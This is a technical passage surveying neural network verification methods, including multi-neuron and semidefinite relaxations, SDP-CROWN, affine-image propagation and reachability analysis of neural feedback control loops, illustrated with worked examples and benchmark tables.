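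Multi-neuron relaxations consider several ReLUs together. In the running example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both range from $-2$ to $2$, but they can't both be extreme, since $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$ everywhere on the square. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (z + |z|)/2$, this gives

$$h_1 + h_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + \frac{|z_1| + |z_2|}{2} \le x_1 + 1.$$

The two triangles gave only $x_1 + 2$. With this inequality, the bound on $y$ becomes $[0, 2]$. The improvement comes entirely from knowing which pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ are possible. If the two values could vary independently, $y$ could reach 4, and no valid relaxation could exclude that value.

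Semidefinite relaxations, including the recent SDP-CROWN, also escape the barrier by relating neurons to one another. The next section covers them.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

With a tighter relaxation, an ideally built network would also get exact bounds for a wider range of functions. Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box.

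| Function of one variable | Intervals | CROWN and DeepPoly | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decreases | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any piecewise linear function | no | open | open | yes |

The function $|x|$ belongs to the second row, and the triangle relaxation of the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives its true maximum on $[-1, 1]$, because the two upper lines, $0.5x + 0.5$ and $-0.5x + 0.5$, add up to 1.

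With two or more variables, the triangle relaxation, like intervals, gives inexact bounds even for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The natural network for this function is $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its true maximum on $[0,1]^2$ is 1, but the triangle bound is 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. A relaxation that considers the ReLU together with $x_2$ includes the inequality $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which gives a bound of exactly 1.

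### A barrier for multi-neuron relaxations

Despite these successes, a verifier can't always get exact bounds by considering enough neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, even for an ideal relaxation that computes the convex hull of each whole layer.

Their example starts from the square $[-1,1]^2$ and computes

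$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes that run along the axes to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The point $(1,1)$ lies halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex enclosure contains it, but no input produces it. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. Its minimum over the reachable pairs is 1, but it equals 0 at $(1,1)$, so the lower bound from any convex enclosure is at most 0.

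The error can be arbitrarily large, both in absolute terms and relative to the true range. It persists even when the relaxation covers several layers at once, as long as it covers less than a fixed fraction of the network, because one can insert layers that copy their input until no group of layers spans both halves of the example. Covering the whole network at once would give exact bounds, but that is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

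Rewriting the network is one of two changes that provably restore exact bounds. For any network and input set, an equivalent network exists on which the ideal layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction adds ReLUs that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range in advance and is no use as an algorithm for finding it.

Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the negative result for triangles, but Baader and colleagues required exact bounds on every box, whereas the rewriting theorem concerns one fixed input set. For such a set, the same clipping would make even plain interval bounds exact, since two ReLUs in sequence can cut an interval off at both ends. The contrast does hold for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where one network gets exact multi-neuron bounds on every box.

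The other change is to partition the input set into polytopes that remain convex polytopes after every layer. The ideal relaxation is exact on each of these pieces, but in general it can lose precision on any other piece. The running example needs only one piece, because the square becomes a diamond, then a triangle, then an interval. Splitting with single-neuron relaxations never needs fewer pieces than this partitioning under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues use, and in one of their examples it needs exponentially more.

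### Branch and bound with neuron splits

No convex relaxation is complete on its own, so complete verifiers combine one with branch and bound. They can split the input set, as with the strips in the interval section, or split on the sign of an unstable neuron. After a neuron split, that neuron's ReLU is linear in both subproblems and needs no relaxation.

Suppose the property in the running example is $y \le 2.5$. The triangle bound of 3 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier splits on $z_1$. If $z_1 \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2$, so the property holds. If $z_1 \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, and the bound at the corner $(1,1)$ is still 3. Splitting this case on $z_2$ gives $y = 2x_1$ or $y = x_1 + x_2$, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three final cases instead of the four in exact propagation, because the relaxation made it unnecessary to split the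 case $z_1 \le 0$ on $z_2$. In a large network, having fewer cases can determine whether the proof finishes.

Each split also adds a condition on the inputs, which a simple backward pass ignores. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$, the output is $x_1 + x_2$, whose minimum over the whole square is $-2$. But every input in this case satisfies $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The verifier β-CROWN uses such a condition by subtracting a multiple of it, so that

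$$y \ge (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) \quad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0.$$

With $\beta = 1$ the lower bound rises to 0.

Cutting planes are inequalities that every true assignment of the neurons satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. For example, adding $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$ to the triangle relaxation proves $y \le 2.5$ without any splits. Finding useful cuts takes time, so a verifier has to balance that time against the splits the cuts save.

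### Clipping the input set

Verifiers usually compute the bounds for hidden neurons once and reuse them for every subproblem, because updating them takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) updates them using the linear constraints that backward substitution has already produced.

In the running example, the first pass gives $y \le x_1 + 2$, which proves $y \le 2.5$ wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$. New bounds on the remaining strip then prove $y \le 2.5$ there too, as in the zonotope refinement of Koller and colleagues.

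This version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box with a simple formula and then re-evaluates the stored lines for every neuron on the smaller box. In one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new pass. Complete clipping keeps the exact cut instead of enclosing it in a box. To find the minimum of $a^\top x + c$ over a box when $g^\top x + h \le 0$, it maximises

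$$(a + \beta g)^\top \hat x - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta h$$

over a single number $\beta \ge 0$. This function is concave and made of straight pieces, so sorting the points where its slope changes is enough to find the maximum. With several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A standard linear programming solver that stopped after 10 iterations took about 880 times as long for similar accuracy.

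The table shows the effect on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input set.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: no clipping → relaxed → complete | Total time: no clipping → relaxed → complete |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of control systems (lsnc) | 142.3 → 66.4 → 5.3 million | 115 → 98 → 84 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 → 2.6 → 1.5 million | 281 → 150 → 169 s |
| Networks inside computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 → 2.3 → 2.1 million | 1,581 → 1,166 → 2,846 s |

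Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% on the first benchmark, but reduced the time by only 27%. On the third, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping. Clipping barely changed the number of verified properties, adding one on the aircraft benchmark. The benefit was clearer on harder problems. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, the verifier reached the three-day limit without clipping but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping. On a larger version, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

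Zhou and colleagues also tested clipping with neuron splits, together with BICCOS, a method that generates cutting planes. The table gives the share of test instances that each combination verified.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper limit for any verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Larger CIFAR-10 classifier | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
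| CIFAR-100 benchmark | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet benchmark | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

Cuts helped most on the two smaller networks, while clipping helped most on the two larger benchmarks. Almost no instances remain unsettled on the digit classifier, compared with 18.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Relaxing only a few neurons together

Cutting planes can also tighten the bounds before any splitting starts, but computing them for all neurons takes a long time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose two or three unstable neurons from one layer at a time. They do this by adapting a branch-and-bound rule for picking the next split, since a neuron worth splitting on probably has a triangle relaxation that is too loose.

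For the chosen neurons, the method constructs inequalities of the same form as $h_1 + h_2 - 0.5(z_1 + z_2) \le t$ and looks for the smallest valid $t$. It bounds the left side separately for each combination of signs and keeps the largest result, so the inequality holds in every case. In the running example, all four combinations give $t = 1$, which gives the cut $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$ again. Two neurons require 4 inequalities, three require 20 and four would require 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

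They added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes each.

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| DeepPoly and a few neurons together | 301 | 619 s |
| DeepPoly and nearly all neurons in groups | 94 | 4,622 s |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone. The full method, which treats nearly all neurons in groups, solved fewer than half as many as DeepPoly because computing the tighter bounds used up the time. The exception was a network with multiplication and softmax layers, where the full method solved all 36 queries and the partial one solved 29.

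The averages cover different sets of solved queries, so the 17% reduction in time is only a rough comparison. On many easy queries the partial method was slower, since DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough. The test was also narrow. Four of the six networks contributed 36 queries each, all about the same image, and the comparison was with other versions of Marabou rather than with verifiers such as β-CROWN.

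## Ellipsoids and semidefinite bounds

An ellipsoid is a stretched and rotated ball, so it can represent an ℓ2 input set without the corners that a box would add. Ellipsoids also lead naturally to semidefinite programs, which bound a network with quadratic inequalities instead of linear ones. Their bounds can be much tighter than those from the triangle relaxation, but the programs are too slow for large networks. Recent verifiers therefore use them only to derive better linear bounds.

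### What ReLU does to an ellipsoid

An ellipsoid is the image of a ball under an affine map:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, c + Au \;:\; \lVert u\rVert_2 \le 1 \,\}.$$

An ellipsoid is the set of points $c + Au$ with $\lVert u\rVert_2 \le 1$. A zonotope has a similar formula, but limits each factor in $u$ separately instead of limiting their sum of squares. An affine layer $Wx + b$ changes $c$ to $Wc + b$ and $A$ to $WA$, so its exact output set is also an ellipsoid. The largest value of $a^\top x$ over the original ellipsoid is $a^\top c + \lVert A^\top a\rVert_2$.

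In the running example, let the input set be the disc of radius 1, and call the inputs to the two ReLUs $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Since $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt 2$. ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so it maps this disc onto the quarter where both coordinates are non-negative. The quarter disc has two straight edges, so it is not an ellipse.

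A verifier could enclose the quarter disc in a new ellipse, but the bound depends heavily on the choice of ellipse. The smallest enclosing circle gives $y \le 2.83$. An ellipse that is narrow along the diagonal $h_1 = h_2$ and long across it can give $y \le 2$, the true maximum. The best ellipse depends on the property, so it makes sense to find it by solving an optimisation program.

### Quadratic constraints

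Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe both the input set and the network by quadratic inequalities. The unit disc needs only one, $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 \ge 0$. A box needs one per coordinate, $(x_i - l_i)(u_i - x_i) \ge 0$. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, the conditions are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

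The third condition means that $h$ equals either $0$ or $z$, and the first two require it to be the larger of the two. Together, the three conditions describe ReLU exactly, whereas the triangle relaxation also contains points that are not on its graph.

To prove $y \le d$, the verifier tries to write $d - y$ as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For the disc, the following identity does this with $d = 2$:

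$$2 - y = (1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2) + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[(1-h_i)^2 + (h_i - z_i)^2\Big] - \sum_{i=1}^{2} h_i(h_i - z_i).$$

The first term is non-negative on the disc, the squares are never negative, and the last sum is zero because of the ReLU condition. So $y \le 2$ everywhere on the disc. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out.

Finding such an identity means choosing a multiplier for each constraint so that the remainder is a sum of squares. Control engineers call this the S-procedure. The remainder is a quadratic form, which is a sum of squares exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that the form is never negative. Optimising a linear objective under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), which is convex.

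A true property may have no proof of this kind. For example, if box constraints replace the disc constraint, the best bound on the square $[-1,1]^2$ is 2.41, which is tighter than the triangle bound of 3 but above the true maximum of 2.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, explain where this looseness comes from. They replace every product of two variables with a new variable and arrange the new variables in a matrix. If the matrix has rank one, its entries are products of pairs of numbers from a single list, and it describes the network exactly. Dropping the rank condition makes the problem convex but also admits matrices that no input produces.

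Fazlyab and colleagues compared their SDP with a linear program on random networks with ten inputs and one output. The table shows average upper bounds over 100 networks, with a small box as the input set.

| Hidden layers | True maximum | SDP bound | Linear program bound | SDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 s |
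| 4 | – | 47.74 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

With two layers, the SDP bound is 24% above the true maximum, while the linear program's bound is almost four times too high. The gap between the two methods keeps growing with depth. The table includes exact solver results only up to two layers, so it does not show how loose the SDP bound becomes in deeper networks.

Part of the tightness comes from constraints that link pairs of neurons. The slope between any two points on the ReLU graph lies between 0 and 1, which gives a quadratic inequality for every pair of neurons, even across layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found that these constraints helped considerably in deep networks, although most of them were redundant.

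The same program can also find the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the outputs, by treating the ellipsoid's centre and shape as unknowns. *Reach-SDP* (2020) does this for systems with a neural network controller. It notes that polytopes can be very tight if their sides face the right directions, but that ellipsoids scale better.

### Why semidefinite programs do not scale

The matrix in the SDP has a row and a column for each neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. According to *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026), the usual solvers, interior-point methods, need time proportional to $n^3$ per iteration for an $n \times n$ matrix. Ten times as many neurons therefore means about a thousand times as much work per iteration. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best solvers and hardware cannot solve the SDP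 for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

One remedy is to write the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only a few columns. Zhang and colleagues use two columns, and their solving time grew roughly linearly with network size. However, the smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, where the value is not a valid bound on the network. The verifier therefore needs a separate certificate that the solution is globally optimal, and Zhang and colleagues develop a way to search for one.

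They also tighten the SDP by requiring products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative, which the standard version does not enforce. On 100 test networks, their bound matched the exact answer 95% of the time.

Another remedy, used by Maleki and colleagues, is to impose the semidefinite condition only on selected 2 × 2 blocks of the matrix. This gives a second-order cone program, which is easier to solve. With the same linear constraints, its bound lies between those of the linear program and the full SDP. They also tried a cascade that uses fast methods first and slower ones only for the wrong labels that remain unresolved. On a fully connected digit classifier, the cascade matched the SDP's verified accuracy in up to 86% less time. These experiments used ℓ∞ boxes.

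### A joint bound for a ball

SDP-CROWN solves a small SDP for each layer in closed form and uses the result in CROWN's backward pass. In the running example, this helps on the disc of radius 1, where the true maximum is 2.

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|
| Enclose the disc in a square, then use intervals | 4 |
| Bound each hidden neuron separately on the disc | 2.83 |
| Use CROWN's upper line for each neuron | 2.41 |
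| Use the ball constraint on both neurons together | 2 |

On the disc, each hidden neuron is at most $\sqrt 2$, so adding the two maxima gives an upper bound of 2.83 on $y$. CROWN gets a tighter bound because it adds the neurons' linear upper bounds before taking a maximum. Each neuron satisfies $h_i \le 0.5z_i + \sqrt2/2$, so $y \le x_1 + \sqrt 2$, which is at most 2.41.

The last row uses the same formula as the multi-neuron relaxation in the previous section, $y = x_1 + (|z_1| + |z_2|)/2$.

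Separate intervals allow both $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ to equal $\sqrt 2$. But the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ lies in a disc of radius $\sqrt 2$, so $|z_1| + |z_2| \le \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore $y \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$.

The same calculation works for any number of neurons. If the inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to $n$ ReLUs lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero, separate intervals allow $\sum_i |z_i|$ to reach $n\rho$, but on the ball it cannot exceed $\sqrt n\,\rho$. These bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is also the ratio of the distance from the centre of a box to its corners to the radius of the ball inside it.

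Chiu, Chen and colleagues prove the general version for a weighted sum $c^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. For any slopes $g$ and any $z$ in the centred ball,

$$c^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\ge\; g^\top z - \rho\,\big\lVert \min(c - g,\, g,\, 0)\big\rVert_2,$$

where the minimum applies to each coordinate separately. With CROWN's slopes, the ordinary bound has the same form but uses the ℓ1 norm, which can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large. Setting $c = (-1,-1)$, $g = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $\rho = \sqrt 2$ gives the bound $y \le x_1 + 1$ again. No smaller constant is possible for these slopes, since $y = 2$ at the input $(1, 0)$. If the ball is not centred at zero, the formula needs one extra parameter per layer, which the verifier optimises.

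### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on networks they had retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The figures below come from a later comparison in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives verified accuracy, with the average time per image in brackets. An attack provides the upper limit on verified accuracy.

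| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 39% (49 s) | 29% | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 50.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 0% (2.4 s) | 16.5% (125 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (5.2 s) | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0% (8.2 s) | 0% (150 s) | 77% | 79.5% (33 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 0% (3.2 s) | 3% (143 s) | 33% | 49.5% (9.0 s) | 59.5% |
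| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (139 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (39 s) | 72.5% |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The last network has about 65,500 neurons, far too many for a full SDP. β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, with a limit of 150 seconds per image here, but splitting reduces the difference only slightly on the convolutional networks.

The Lipschitz product multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, which takes about a second or less for the whole network. On MNIST ConvSmall, it certifies 77.5% of images, only 4 points fewer than SDP-CROWN. Much of SDP-CROWN's improvement over α-CROWN on this network is therefore available to any method that tracks ℓ2 distances when the network is trained to keep them small. On CNN-B, SDP-CROWN leads the Lipschitz product by a larger margin, 16.5 points.

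The retraining also reduces accuracy. ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of digits correctly, while an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture reaches 98.5%.

On the fully connected network, β-CROWN certifies more images than SDP-CROWN. In the 2025 experiments, a full SDP certified 53% of images on this network, taking 0.3 hours per image. That exceeds the 2026 upper limit of 50.5% for the same network and radius, so either the test conditions differed slightly or some of the SDP's certificates were wrong.

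### Geometric and functional loss

The 2026 paper distinguishes two reasons a layer's bound can be loose. The verifier's set of ReLU inputs may be larger than the true set (geometric loss), or the linear bound may be looser than it needs to be on the verifier's set (functional loss).

α-CROWN has only geometric loss. In the running example, it builds its lines for a square of possible pairs $(z_1, z_2)$, including the corner $(\sqrt 2, \sqrt 2)$. The sum of the two lines touches the true value of $h_1 + h_2$ at this corner, so it cannot be lower on the square. But the corner lies outside the disc, which in that direction reaches only $(1, 1)$.

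SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set but keeps α-CROWN's slopes and adjusts only the constant, which can cause functional loss. For a single ReLU neuron on $[-2, 2]$, the upper line is $0.5z + 1$. Suppose $z$ is now known to be at most 1. The line still touches the graph at $z = -2$, so it cannot be lowered without changing its slope, and the bound at $z = 1$ remains 1.5. Tilting the line to $(z + 2)/3$ reduces that bound to 1, the true maximum. The 2026 method therefore optimises the slopes too.

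### Why axis-aligned ellipsoids fail

SDP-CROWN also has geometric loss on many networks because it uses only axis-aligned ellipsoids, which keep its formula simple. A weight matrix usually rotates an ellipsoid, so the method has to enclose the result in a larger, axis-aligned one.

Suppose a layer computes $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_1 + 0.1x_2$ on the disc of radius 1. The two neurons are nearly equal, so the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, and $z_2 - z_1$ stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. An axis-aligned ellipse centred at zero has to be wide in both coordinates to contain the point $(1, 1)$, so $z_2 - z_1$ reaches at least 2 on it, which is 20 times the true maximum. A plain box gives about the same bound.

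The factor of 20 is the condition number of the layer's matrix after its rows are rescaled, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretching factor to its smallest. Chiu and colleagues prove that the enclosure is too wide by this factor in the narrowest direction. The problem is milder on the retrained networks, where even a simple ball around each layer's values is nearly tight.

The affine-image method avoids the enclosure by keeping the equation $z = Wx + b$ along with the ellipsoid that contains $x$. If the input set is an ellipsoid, the method represents the set of inputs to the first ReLU layer exactly. At later layers, the affine step adds no geometric error, but errors from earlier ReLUs remain.

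### Replacing the dense constraint

Keeping the equation makes the SDP harder. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the input ellipsoid's half-axes, and let $\lambda_j \ge 0$ be the multiplier for neuron $j$. The bound contains a penalty $\sigma$, which should be as small as possible but must satisfy

$$\sigma I \succeq M, \qquad M = D W^\top \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, W D,$$

where $\succeq$ means that $\sigma I - M$ is positive semidefinite. In other words, $\sigma$ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of $M$. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, $M$ has more than nine million entries, and it changes whenever the optimiser adjusts $\lambda$.

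SDP-CROWN in effect uses the simpler condition $\sigma \ge \lVert WD\rVert_2^2 \max_j \lambda_j$. This treats every direction as if the layer stretched it by the largest factor, and every neuron as if it had the largest multiplier. The affine-image method instead requires, for every row $i$,

$$\sigma \;\ge\; M_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}|,$$

where the $l_i$ are positive numbers that the verifier can choose. This condition is called scaled diagonal dominance. It guarantees the semidefinite condition for any choice of $l$, so the verifier stays sound, and checking it takes only sums along the rows.

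In the two-neuron layer above, with both multipliers equal to 1,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 2.005. Plain row sums, with $l_1 = l_2$, give 2.1. Setting $l_2$ to about one-twentieth of $l_1$ lowers the value to 2.005, so the approximation loses nothing here. In larger matrices some loss can remain, because taking absolute values in the row sums prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling.

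Convolutional layers suit this method because each neuron depends on only a small window of the image. Two inputs have a non-zero entry in $M$ only if they appear together in some window. With 4 × 4 windows, each position shares a window only with positions in the 7 × 7 neighbourhood around it, so most of the matrix is zero and a graphics processor can compute the rest quickly.

### Results on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

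The second set of experiments used networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Their Lipschitz products range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the retrained networks. On these networks, the Lipschitz method certified none of the images. "Normal" and "adversarial" in the table describe how the networks were trained, and CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4 are also adversarially trained.

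| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal, 0.15 | 3% (2.3 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal, 8/255 | 5% (2.3 s) | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
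| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 12.5% (118 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

On the last two networks, the original SDP-CROWN does about as well as β-CROWN. The affine-image method certifies at least two and a half times as many images as either, and branching adds another 4.5 to 9.5 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the affine-image method takes about three times as long as SDP-CROWN, but even with branching it is faster than β-CROWN. Between 11% and 14.5% of the CIFAR-10 images remain undecided, with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

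The new method also helps on the retrained networks, though by less. On MNIST ConvSmall it certifies 84% of images, and with branching it reaches the upper limit of 84.5%. These experiments used the same balls as SDP-CROWN, without the affine-image constraint, so the improvement comes from optimising the linear bounds. On the other networks, switching off parts of the method showed that the free slopes, the affine image and the scaling factors each tightened the bounds.

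All five networks in the last table are small. The CIFAR-10 networks have about 9,300 neurons each, and the network with 65,500 neurons was one of those retrained for a small Lipschitz constant. The experiments applied the affine-image constraint only at the first layer, where the set is exact, so they do not test how well it works deeper in a network. The radii are also modest, as an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 allows one colour value to change by 32 brightness steps, or 1,000 values to change by one step each.

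The theorem extends to other norms, including ℓ∞ boxes, but the published comparison covers only ℓ2 balls and ReLU networks. For a box, α-CROWN's intervals already fit the input set, so an affine image may help less.

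## Feedback loops, where enclosure error grows over time

In the earlier sections, a set passes through a network once. A network that controls a machine runs again and again. It reads the machine's state (positions, speeds, angles), chooses an action such as a force, and reads the new state a fraction of a second later:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t, \pi(x_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the network and $f$ describes the physics of the machine, which control engineers call the plant. The usual property is reach-avoid, which requires the system to reach a goal set from every state in an initial set without entering any unsafe set on the way.

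A verifier encloses the states after each step and uses that enclosure as the input set for the next step, so any excess width compounds. If the plant neither spreads states apart nor draws them together, an excess of 1% per step makes the enclosure about 145 times as wide as the true set of states after 500 steps. A controller that draws states together also shrinks the excess, but only if the enclosures capture that effect.

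### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, and its initial states form a square centred at the origin. After one step the true set is a diamond, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including corners that no state occupies, and boxing the result multiplies the width by $\sqrt 2$ again. After eight steps the true set has returned to the original square, but the box is $(\sqrt 2)^8 = 16$ times as wide, a growth known as the wrapping effect.

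Shorter steps make the enclosure error worse. Rotating a box by a small angle $\theta$ and enclosing the result in a new box multiplies the width by $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, so a full turn in 360 steps of one degree gives a box about 480 times too wide.

Zonotopes and ellipsoids have no such error here, because affine maps are exact for both. A polytope with fixed side directions falls in between. An octagon with a side facing every 45 degrees can represent both the square and the diamond, so it adds no error in this example, but it would add some at other angles.

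*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) measured an early version of this tradeoff on a simple system with a position and a velocity. The method solves linear programs to place each side of the enclosure. Increasing the number of sides from 4 to 8 and then 35 shrank the reachable sets, but computing time grew linearly with the number of sides.

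Splitting the initial set also reduced the enclosure's excess area, measured relative to the smallest box around simulated states. Without splitting, linear programs took 0.63 seconds and had an excess of 848, while the semidefinite method Reach-SDP took 20.3 seconds and had an excess of 206. With the initial set split into 16 cells, both methods had an excess of about 20, but linear programs took 10 seconds and semidefinite programs took 347.

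### Keeping the link between state and action

Conservatism can also enter between the controller and the plant. Suppose the network from the running example is the controller, and the plant updates the first state variable by

$$x_1' = x_1 - 0.5y.$$

On the square $[-1,1]^2$, the network computes $y = x_1 + \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, so the true range of $x_1' = x_1 - 0.5y$ is $[-1, 0]$. A verifier that bounds $y$ separately and then combines that range with the range of $x_1$ gets $[-1,1] - 0.5\,[0,2] = [-2,1]$. This is three times as wide as the true range, even though the bound on $y$ is exact. The lower bound of $-2$ comes from pairing $x_1 = -1$ with $y = 2$, but the network outputs 2 only when $x_1 = 1$.

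The zonotope formula from earlier, $y = x_1 + 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$, keeps the link:

$$x_1' = 0.5x_1 - 0.5 - 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2 \in [-1.5,\, 0.5].$$

This range is narrower, even though the zonotope's own bound on $y$, $[-1,3]$, is twice as wide as the true one. In a feedback loop, a looser description of the action that keeps its dependence on the state can therefore be better than an exact range that omits it.

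For a linear plant and a ReLU controller, the link between state and action can be kept exactly. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) write the state and the action with the same factors and add their generators, instead of adding the two sets as if they were independent. This gives the exact set of next states as a union of constrained zonotopes. The number of zonotopes can grow exponentially, so they also give a version that keeps a single enclosure.

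Symbolic zonotopes extend this bookkeeping over many steps. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) give every factor a permanent label. When the verifier combines two sets, it adds the coefficients of factors with the same label, so those coefficients can cancel.

The labels are useful when a digital controller holds its action constant while the verifier divides the control period into shorter steps. Trapiello and colleagues give the example

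$$x(1) = -x(0) + u, \qquad x(2) = -x(1) + u,$$

where $x(0)$ and $u$ each lie in $[-1,1]$. Substitution gives $x(2) = x(0)$, so the true range is still $[-1,1]$. Without labels, the verifier treats the two appearances of $u$ as unrelated and gets $[-2,2]$ and then $[-3,3]$.

Each step adds new factors for activation errors and disturbances, so the verifier applies order reduction after every step, which removes some links.

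### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Most plants contain products, sines and other curved functions, which linear formulas can only approximate. A polynomial zonotope lets the factors appear in products and powers:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i} \Big(\prod_{k} \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_{j} \beta_j\, \tilde g_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1] \,\Big\}.$$

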